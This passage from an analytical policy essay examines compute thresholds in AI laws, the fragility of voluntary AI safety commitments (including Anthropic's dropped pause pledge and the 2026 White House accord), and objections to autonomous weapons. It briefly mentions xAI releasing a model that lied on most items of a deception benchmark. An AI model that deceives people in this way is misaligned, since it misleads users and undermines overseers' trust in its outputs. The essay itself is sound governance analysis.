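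Even training compute is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the operations that produced its synthetic training data, and whether it should count repeated work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They also cite estimates that 10–20% of training compute now goes into the stages after a model learns to predict text. SB 53 counts those stages. Regulators can settle the other two questions as well, but different states may settle them differently, and a developer near the threshold will prefer whichever method gives the lower count.

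### How well does training compute track capability?

A single pair like A and B shows that training compute is an imperfect measure. The more common such pairs are, the more often a law based on it will go wrong.

The Institute for Law & AI wrote in April 2025 that compute "correlates strongly with advanced capabilities". It argued that if two models do the same amount of inference, the one with more training usually performs better. In September 2026, Ansari called the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", because models also gain ability from longer reasoning, from the tools and memory developers add, and from techniques that pack more ability into a smaller model. Both can be right, since a strong correlation leaves room for many exceptions, especially among models that different developers trained in different years.

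Neither source measures the correlation. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 cited in this debate is mostly about individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1's release. OpenAI's experiments on monitoring found that a smaller model could nearly match a larger one if it reasoned for longer. These are good examples of ability without a correspondingly large training run, but they involve school-like tasks and provide little basis for estimating how many dangerous models a given cut-off would miss.

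A model's danger also depends on how developers release it and how people use it, not only on its abilities. Bommasani and colleagues point out that training compute accounts for neither release nor use. They add that models for different kinds of data, such as text and video, need very different amounts of computation. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of data would help with that problem, but not with release and use.

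To choose a good threshold, a regulator would need to know what share of dangerous models each cut-off would catch and how many harmless ones it would also catch. Engineers can measure the equivalent for a monitor by testing it on thousands of known cases. Regulators have few models to learn from, and people disagree about which of those are dangerous.

### A screen or a verdict?

If exceeding the compute threshold meant a ban, model A's developer would have good reason to complain. If it only leads to closer testing, A can be tested and pass. A ban based on compute alone needs a threshold that separates A from B, but a screen only has to send B to testers who can tell them apart. Any threshold below 8 × 10²⁴ does that. When compute is used as a screen, the two models therefore raise a threshold dispute about how many harmless models are worth testing to catch B.

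Suppose that developers train 1,000 general-purpose models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A cut-off of 10²⁵ flags 60 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Accurate tests will clear the 52 harmless models, but nobody will test the 2 dangerous ones below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to 5 × 10²⁴ flags 100 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones. If each test costs $1 million, catching the ninth dangerous model costs an extra $40 million, which may well be worth it.

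A compute screen can stop being useful if dangerous models come to need little enough compute to train. If catching all 10 dangerous models required testing 900 of the 1,000, a regulator might as well test everything. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute will become a worse proxy if inference continues to matter, and worse still if AI systems discover designs that need less training. So there could eventually be a good category objection even to screening by compute.

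Many defenders of compute thresholds want to use them only to screen models. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold may work best as an easy-to-apply initial filter, and the Institute for Law & AI recommends following it with capability tests. Ansari rejects training compute as a complete basis for regulation but considers it a useful way to find models that deserve attention.

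Experts took a similar view in a survey published by an Oxford group. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Regulators should not use compute thresholds alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
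| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The third statement divided the experts more than any of the other 97. Private-sector respondents also leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (an average of −0.17), while the rest favoured it (0.79). Some of the private-sector respondents may have worked for companies that would face the scrutiny, but they may also have known more about how easily a developer can stay below a threshold. The survey took place in September and October 2024, just as o1 was being released, so opinions may have changed since. Schuett and colleagues note that the majority view agreed with earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Heim and Koessler.

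The EU's law works partly as a screen. A's developer can present evidence that A poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate B as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and can take into account B's number of users and access to tools. The law can therefore cover dangerous models that the screen misses, but somebody has to notice them, because B's developer has no duty to notify the AI Office about a model below the threshold.

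SB 53 provides neither route. That matters less for A, which is below California's threshold and would face mainly reporting duties above it. The gap is more serious for B, and California's legislators knew about it. They wrote in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

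Regulators could drop the compute threshold and base the law directly on dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if a developer's duties begin when it discovers such an ability, it has a reason not to look. A compute threshold can avoid this problem by requiring tests before anyone knows the results, but only for models above it. A low threshold therefore catches more of the dangerous models and also leaves fewer developers free to avoid finding out what their models can do.

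### Should the law cover companies instead of models?

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that danger comes from a developer's activities as a whole. A foreign government might steal a secret algorithm from a careless company and use it to train powerful models. A company might have a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows about them. The two might be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model.

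One proposal is to cover companies according to what they spend. Under its illustrative wording, a law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company above that threshold might have to report regularly on new abilities in any of its systems, including unreleased ones. Nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, which is a recurring problem for laws that attach duties to each model.

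A law's trigger determines which companies it covers, and its duties are what those companies must do. The stolen algorithm example is a good objection to duties that concern only models, but not to a compute trigger, because a law could require any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to protect its algorithms and vet its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step.

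SB 53 uses training compute and revenue to determine which developers count as large, and it requires those developers to describe how they govern themselves internally, protect unreleased models, and manage the risks of using models internally. A critic who wants stricter duties can therefore ask the Legislature to add them without replacing the compute and revenue criteria.

Spending is also a proxy, so a version of the two-model example applies to it. If one company spends $2 billion on harmless systems and another spends $300 million on a dangerous one, any spending limit that covers the second company also covers the first. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to proxies as such, and they prefer spending because frontier companies change more slowly than their models and legislators without technical training can follow those changes more easily. If they are right, a spending trigger would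 need fewer updates, which is an advantage because updates have come slowly.

Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of triggers based on company size. They note that DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer, produced highly influential models, and that leading AI companies can also look small by measures such as headcount. A headcount rule would also cover huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. A threshold that counted only spending on AI development would avoid covering those companies, but a small developer with an efficient method could still stay below it.

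Companies might also try to divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. SB 53 takes this approach by including affiliates' revenue in a developer's total.

They find it harder to answer the worry about dangerous models from small developers. They admit that regulating the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good solution for the remaining risk. Strict controls on who can possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would help even against models that regulators don't know about.

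## Do voluntary commitments fail because they are weak or because they are voluntary?

A voluntary commitment binds only the companies that make it, and they can later withdraw it, whereas a law with a compute threshold binds every developer above the threshold.

Critics complain that voluntary commitments are weak because companies word them vaguely, attach no dates and let nobody outside check whether they have kept them. A company could fix all of these problems and its commitment would still be voluntary, so this is a threshold dispute. Critics also complain that a company will withdraw any commitment it can as soon as keeping it becomes expensive. If they are right, clearer wording and an auditor won't help, which makes this a category objection.

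### Why a promise might always give way

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made the category objection in July 2024. Their target was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a document in which a company says what safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes their conclusion that RSPs "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". The argument has four premises:

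1. A company can withdraw or rewrite a voluntary promise whenever its leaders choose.
2. Sooner or later, keeping the promise will cost the company a great deal, for example by making it pause while its rivals carry on.
3. The investors and computing suppliers who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate that cost.
4. Nothing else makes it more expensive to go back on the promise than to keep it.

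The first premise is nearly true by definition, though a company that used a promise to attract customers or investors might face legal claims for misleading them. Whether the second is true depends on the promise. Publishing a safety report will never be much of a burden, but a company that pauses development might lose its place among the leaders.

Companies do sometimes give up money for a principle, so the claim about investors is too strong if it means they never do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But losing a contract is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead over competitors.

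Most of the disagreement is about the last premise. Companies that break promises do lose trust among their customers, staff and legislators. The objection holds only if that loss is too small to deter them, and a simple model shows how small it would have to be.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies have each promised to hold back new models until the models meet a safety standard. If both keep the promise, each gains 10 units of whatever it values. If both break it, they race each other and gain 6 each. If only one breaks it, that company gains 12 and the other gains 1. A company that breaks the promise also loses s through damage to its reputation.

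| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its promise | 10 | 1 |
| Company breaks its promise | 12 − s | 6 − s |

When s is below 2, each company does better by breaking its promise, whatever its rival does. Both therefore break their promises and end up with 6 or less, although both would have preferred 10. When s is between 2 and 5, each company does best by copying the other, so they may both keep their promises or both break them. When s is above 5, each company does better by keeping its promise, whatever its rival does.

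In the middle range, a company has to guess what its rival will do. With s = 3, keeping the promise is the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to keep its own. With s = 4, that threshold falls to one-third.

Better drafting can raise s. A company loses its reputation only if outsiders notice the breach and agree that it is one, so s is roughly the loss from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. Suppose the loss from exposure is 10. If the promise is so vague that outsiders recognise a breach only 10% of the time, s is 1 and both companies break their promises. If clear terms and a good auditor raise the chance to 60%, s is 6 and both companies keep their promises, which means the vague promises failed because they were weak.

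Now suppose that models improve and the payoff from being the only company to break its promise becomes 30, because the first to release a much stronger model can take over whole markets. Against a rival that keeps its promise, a company does better to keep its own only if s is above 20. Even certain exposure still reduces its payoff by only 10, so no auditor can raise s far enough. At s = 10, each company wants to be the only one to break its promise. If its rival breaks first, it does better to stay behind with its reputation intact (a gain of 1) than to break its promise too (a loss of 4).

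The category objection therefore depends on an empirical claim, that s can't keep up with temptation. The game can't test that claim because its numbers are invented. It also omits repeated dealings between companies. A real company that breaks its word this year may find nobody willing to cooperate next year, and that risk adds to s. The payoffs in the table are only the companies' own, so they leave out any harm that a race does to everyone else.

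### How weak are the promises?

Plenty of evidence supports the complaint that voluntary commitments are weak. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In December 2025, researchers scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its promise.

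A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. So companies had a lot of room to improve using only practices that a competitor had already adopted. The scores only measure what the documents promise, though, and a company can still break a detailed promise.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept a set of promises made to the White House in 2023. The companies averaged about half of the available marks, and most scored nothing for protecting their model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. A company that guarded its weights well but never described how would also have scored nothing, so part of the shortfall may come from companies not disclosing what they did.

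Individual cases show more clearly what went wrong. Gallagher describes several from the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. The company's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for models in that class. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators found the wording clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

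Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. That same month, it released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that people had been using an unannounced new model for those seven days.

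Clearer definitions and an independent referee might have prevented both disputes. They would probably have done less for xAI, whose framework set an exact limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. More careful drafting would have specified which models the limit covered, but a company can still add exceptions to rules it writes for itself.

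### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set capability levels, specified the safeguards each would require, and included a commitment to pause. Gallagher calls it the strongest safety commitment any leading AI company had made. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0, released in February 2026.

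One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gives is that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not good evidence that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies finished.

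The political climate was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that governments would require the same safeguards of everyone as the dangers became clearer. Instead, policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth.

Finally, a company acting alone might be unable to provide the safeguards its own policy would require for the most capable models. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable cyber attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to provide, but it says this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

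Better tests would deal with the ambiguity, but the other two reasons come from what rivals and governments do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the game, a developer that pauses alone gets a payoff of 1. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, likewise told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

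Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, says in a passage quoted by Gallagher that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding them could force a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But in the game, a company can only keep its promise or break it, while a real company can also keep its promise by persuading itself that the condition hasn't been met. Ambiguous tests make that easier, so weak terms and strong temptation can make each other worse.

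This history seems to fit the category objection. Anthropic kept the promise when doing so was manageable. The policy pushed it to develop filters for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it activated a stricter set of safeguards at what it calls a reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise to pause when it foresaw a much heavier burden, as Hermle and Leicht predicted. The withdrawal came early, since Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others don't, has not yet arisen.

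A promise can also be useful before its maker withdraws it. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and Anthropic thinks the policies helped to shape later laws in California, New York and the EU. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, which supported such policies, argued that early ones would create urgency about safeguards and make a pause more likely if the safeguards were late. It also said that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

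Critics disagree about how much blame Anthropic deserves. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company as basically giving up on hard commitments, but argues that breaking them officially shows more integrity than breaking them silently later. If the public punishes an open withdrawal as harshly as a secret breach, companies will have a reason to prefer the secret breach. If it hardly punishes an open withdrawal, s is close to zero for any company willing to publish a new version.

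Gallagher attributes the policy's failure to its requirements having "applied to Anthropic alone". That is a complaint about the promise being unilateral, not voluntary. If several companies had made the same promise, it would still have been voluntary, and it might have held in the middle range of the game.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. But it has adopted what it calls competitor-contingent commitments, under which it aims to follow the recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

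In the game, a conditional promise changes what a company gains by breaking first. Suppose each company promises to hold back for as long as the other does. If one breaks its promise, the other may follow without breaking its own. The first company earns at a rate of 12 until its rival responds, and at a rate of 6 afterward. If the response is immediate, the first company gets 6 instead of 10, so it has no reason to break its promise even if s is zero. If the response takes half the period, the company averages 9, which is still less than 10. It gains by breaking its promise only if the rival needs more than two-thirds of the period to notice and catch up.

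When breaking alone yields 30, that limit shrinks from two-thirds of the period to one-sixth. A conditional promise can therefore withstand far more temptation than reputation alone, provided that rivals can see what the others are doing and react quickly, and that a short lead doesn't become permanent.

Conditional promises are also less risky to make, because a company that keeps one doesn't have to hold back while its rival races. But every company can keep its promise without anything getting safer. If none of them is confident about the others, the condition never holds, and they race and gain 6 each. They lose no reputation, because they haven't broken their promises.

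The Future of Life Institute found conditions like these in AI companies' 2026 calls for restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But each proposal would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company promised to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

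The institute's July 2026 index also has the broadest evidence that companies are withdrawing promises. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, and that some of them cited competitors' behaviour. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, and draws on public documents collected up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company, and Anthropic's average of C+ was the highest.

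Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the graders share its worries. Mistral, which finished last, complained that the method penalised companies that release their models' weights. These are reasons to be careful with the grades, because grading involves a lot of judgement. They are weaker reasons to doubt that four companies changed their pledges, since anyone can compare the old documents with the new ones.

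Four retreats at the companies with some of the strongest policies are good evidence that s was too low for promises to pause unilaterally, but they can't show that it will always be too low. They are also weaker evidence than four independent cases would be, because the companies watch one another and one company's retreat made the next one easier.

### Do promises hold in other industries?

American chemical companies began a voluntary safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. In its early years, members faced no formal penalty for falling short. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members and found that members improved no faster, and possibly more slowly.

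American nuclear operators had more success. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they founded an institute that inspects their plants and shows chief executives how their plants compare with the others. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, thought it worked partly because an accident at any plant would damage every operator, and partly because a government regulator backed it.

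Both conditions make s larger. A serious accident at one AI company might well damage the others too. But nuclear operators at that time mostly sold electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so an operator that neglected safety could not take its neighbour's customers. AI companies compete directly, so the temptation to break a promise is greater.

Legal force doesn't guarantee a high s either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Gallagher gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue at the time, or more than $1 million every half hour. Penalties for breaking promises also give a company a reason to promise less. Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy the law, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with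 tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them.

Gallagher proposes that someone other than the AI companies write the rules. In American accounting, an independent board writes the standards that companies' auditors apply, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Without something similar for AI, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own framework, but that would tell the public very little about whether its models were safe.

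### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page agreement containing a new set of promises. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, while Stan (2026) gives its title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *‘This is a start’*.

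The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that some of the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

The agreement had no penalties and no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson referred to "consequences" for companies that fell short, according to *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026), but nobody announced a way to enforce the agreement.

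*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies added in December. The last column below shows the least a company could do and still keep to the wording of each listed commitment.

| Deadline | Commitment | A company could keep it and still |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Give the team few staff |
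| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Let the audit run on, since no date is set for finishing it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Choose distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Set the standards low |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | Hold the meeting later |

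Deadlines and auditors address the complaint that promises are weak. Before December, a company that had not hired an auditor could say it still planned to. From January, everyone will know whether it has missed the date, which in the game raises the chance of exposure. An auditor can raise that chance further if the audit is thorough and the public learns the result. The gaps in the last column are also weaknesses, and the companies could close them with stricter wording.

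None of this answers the category objection. The commitments remain voluntary, and a company caught breaking them faces no greater consequences than it did in September. Meeting the deadlines will not be good evidence against the objection either, because hiring an auditor costs these companies very little, and the objection is about promises that have become burdensome to keep.

The agreement's most useful feature may be that six rivals signed it together. When s is in the middle range, a company needs some confidence that its competitors will keep their promises, and a joint commitment with shared dates can provide it. But no Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

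Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta and reportedly the accord's chief architect, defended it as a start, not the only thing the industry would ever do. The text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered.

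Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further and said there was no conflict between innovation, technology and safety. If he means that a company gains nothing by neglecting safety, then breaking a promise while others keep theirs yields no more than keeping it, and even a small s is enough. Companies sometimes do gain nothing by neglecting safety, since customers don't want unreliable products. But Huang's claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause.

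Sceptics doubt that the accord changes the incentives. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing.

The threat of government action could make breaking a promise riskier. On the day of the signing, however, Trump promised never to stifle the technology, and Duball reports that he still opposes federal legislation. His position makes the threat less credible, though not empty. In June, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

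Lawsuits may matter more than voluntary commitments. OpenAI faces a class action over a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the plaintiffs argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is no defence. A company can be liable for harm whatever it has promised, so this kind of liability makes racing less profitable even for companies that never signed the accord.

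The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing the company's progress sometimes included not training a model at all. This counts against the idea that commercial pressure always prevents delay, but OpenAI was facing a lawsuit and public alarm, so it may have had commercial reasons to wait.

A harder test will come if an auditor reports that one company's controls are inadequate just as it and its rivals are ready to release much stronger models. The company could delay its launch while the others go ahead, or it could launch anyway and revise its standards afterwards. The accord imposes no penalty for launching, so the outcome would be evidence of how much breaking a promise hurts a company.

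## Are some objections independent of how well a safeguard works?

The category objections so far have mostly been that a safeguard lets through too much harm at every setting. Some critics object to a design for reasons that would hold even if it worked perfectly. Their objections still fit the earlier definition, but they judge the design by something other than performance, such as who makes a decision.

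The clearest examples come from the debate over autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets once someone activates them. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) describes the first concern as "can they do it?", meaning whether the weapons can comply with the laws of war, and argues that the right to dignity matters too. The ICRC similarly separates objections that depend on the limits of technology from objections that don't.

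### Can the weapon tell civilians from combatants?

The objection from the limits of technology rests on the principle of distinction, the rule that armies may attack only combatants and military objects. It has four premises:

1. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, and on fighters who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight.
2. Recognising these people requires an understanding of context.
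3. Autonomous weapons lack that understanding, so they can't recognise them reliably.
4. The laws of war also forbid weapons that nobody can reliably direct at lawful targets.

If all four are true, using autonomous weapons is unlawful.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, gives good examples of the second premise. In some countries men carry guns as a matter of honour, and an unconscious soldier can look to a sensor much like one lying in ambush. But Sparrow, who supports a ban, rejects the third premise as a general claim, because there are few civilians in submarine warfare or air combat, and tanks don't look much like cars. He thought fighting in cities would be too hard for autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future, since it would probably take human-level AI, which seemed much further off in 2016 than it does now.

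Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics of autonomous weapons misread the law, which mainly regulates how armies use weapons. A commander may lawfully launch an attack knowing it will kill civilians, provided the target is military, the commander has minimised the harm, and the harm is proportionate to the military advantage. Wood accepts that the principle of distinction limits where and when commanders may use autonomous weapons, but denies that it supports a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

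The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) bases a version of the objection on how the weapons are used. Commanders don't know who or what will trigger a strike, so before activating the weapon they must judge whether every possible strike would be lawful. A warship will probably still be a military target an hour later, but a soldier may have surrendered. The ICRC would therefore restrict the weapons' targets, area and period of operation, which are all settings. It would ban weapons that target people because it doubts any setting would make them lawful.

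People also disagree about how reliable a weapon has to be. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks it only has to do better than human soldiers. Sparrow replies that the standard for protecting civilians is arguably perfection, because a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three.

### Why might a machine's decision violate dignity?

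The objection from dignity has three premises, and none of them mentions errors:

1. Everyone, including an enemy soldier, has a dignity that forbids others to treat them as a mere object.
2. Killing people in war is compatible with their dignity only if a human being decides to kill them.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, no human being makes that decision.

It follows that killing people with autonomous weapons violates their dignity. In a passage quoted by the ICRC, Heyns says the targets "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

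The second premise needs the most defence, since a soldier can kill someone just as surely as a machine can. Sparrow supports it with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that, even in war, whatever we do to people must be directed at them as persons. A soldier who holds fire because someone might be a civilian is acknowledging that person's rights. If a machine chooses the target, nobody seems to have considered the target as a person.

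### A weapon that errs less than any soldier

Suppose an army attacks 1,000 people. Ordinary soldiers would mistakenly attack 30 who are civilians or trying to surrender. The best soldiers in the world would make 10 such mistakes, and a new autonomous weapon would make one.

| Who or what selects the targets | Unlawful attacks | Attacks without a human decision to kill that person |
|---|---|---|
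| Ordinary soldiers | 30 | 0 |
| The best soldiers | 10 | 0 |
| The new weapon | 1 | 1,000 |
| A perfect version of the weapon | 0 | 1,000 |

The distinction objection doesn't apply to the new weapon if weapons only have to do better than people, but it applies in every row before the last if they have to be perfect. The dignity objection applies equally to both versions of the weapon, and to attacks on lawful targets as well as to mistakes.

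The ICRC considers a similar case, a weapon programmed to recognise enemy combatants. It doubts that anyone could program one, but supposes for the sake of argument that someone has. The weapon would attack whenever a person matched its description of a target, whereas a soldier who saw the same person could choose not to shoot. Programmers could make the weapon hold fire more often, but nobody would be deciding whether to shoot that particular person.

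An objection can survive this thought experiment without being decisive. Using the new weapon instead of ordinary soldiers prevents 29 unlawful attacks, and a supporter of a ban has to explain why dignity matters more than preventing them. Ethik und Militär's *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that dignity might even favour precise weapons that kill at once, because imprecise ones have often left people to die slowly and in misery. The ICRC replies that the general claim of better results is contentious without evidence and depends on context, while concerns about dignity are universal. That reply is reasonable for real weapons, but the thought experiment stipulates the better results, and a universal concern can still be outweighed.

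The comparison also assumes that the army attacks the same number of people either way. Sparrow thinks that robotic weapons make war more likely, because a country can fight without its own soldiers being killed. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that states and armed groups may misuse weapons that target people, and that criminals or terrorists may use them. Better accuracy wouldn't remove these dangers, since a weapon that always hits its intended target is as useful to a murderer as to an army. These objections are about consequences rather than dignity, yet they don't depend on how accurate the weapon is.

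Responsibility is harder to classify. The ICRC lists it among the objections that are independent of technology. But in Sparrow's best-known example, an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and there is nobody to put on trial. If the weapon never did this, there would be no crime to try. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the problem does not arise even for imperfect weapons. They think a commander who sends out robots is responsible for what the robots do, just as a commander who arms child soldiers is responsible for what the children do.

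Simpson and Müller compare a weapon to a bridge, which engineers build to withstand specified loads and floods. If a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys the bridge, people may die without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller think the crucial question is whether killer robots distribute risk fairly, and they argue that some will. Their defence of imperfect weapons doesn't rest simply on the number of lives saved, but it doesn't answer the dignity objection, which also applies to the deaths of lawful targets.

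### Does the dignity objection work?

Sparrow raises a serious objection to his own argument. A robot that is not a moral agent may be only a tool, in which case the officer who launches it does the killing. The officer won't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a target 1,000 kilometres away, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If those killings can be compatible with respect for the victims, it is hard to see why killings by an autonomous weapon can't be. The third premise would then be false, or would rule out much older weapons too.

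Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. What counts as respect depends partly on shared attitudes, as with the treatment of corpses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow thinks public hostility to killer robots shows that most people see their use as a similar insult, a way of treating human beings like vermin. He admits this makes the case against them "(much) weaker" than critics might like, but he still thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban.

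On this version, the objection depends on public opinion, which can change. Rosert and Sauer cite surveys in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. If people are opposed mainly because they expect accidents, the objection depends indirectly on accuracy. A survey could test this by asking about a weapon that never makes mistakes.

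The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker called the dignity objection awkward in The Strategy Bridge in 2018. He thinks nobody has convincingly explained how autonomous weapons would violate dignity. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, likewise says that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. Baker adds that the modern concept of dignity is young and malleable, and that violations would often be invisible. Armies will probably prefer weapons that can operate either autonomously or by remote control, and when one kills someone, outsiders won't know whether a person or the machine chose the target.

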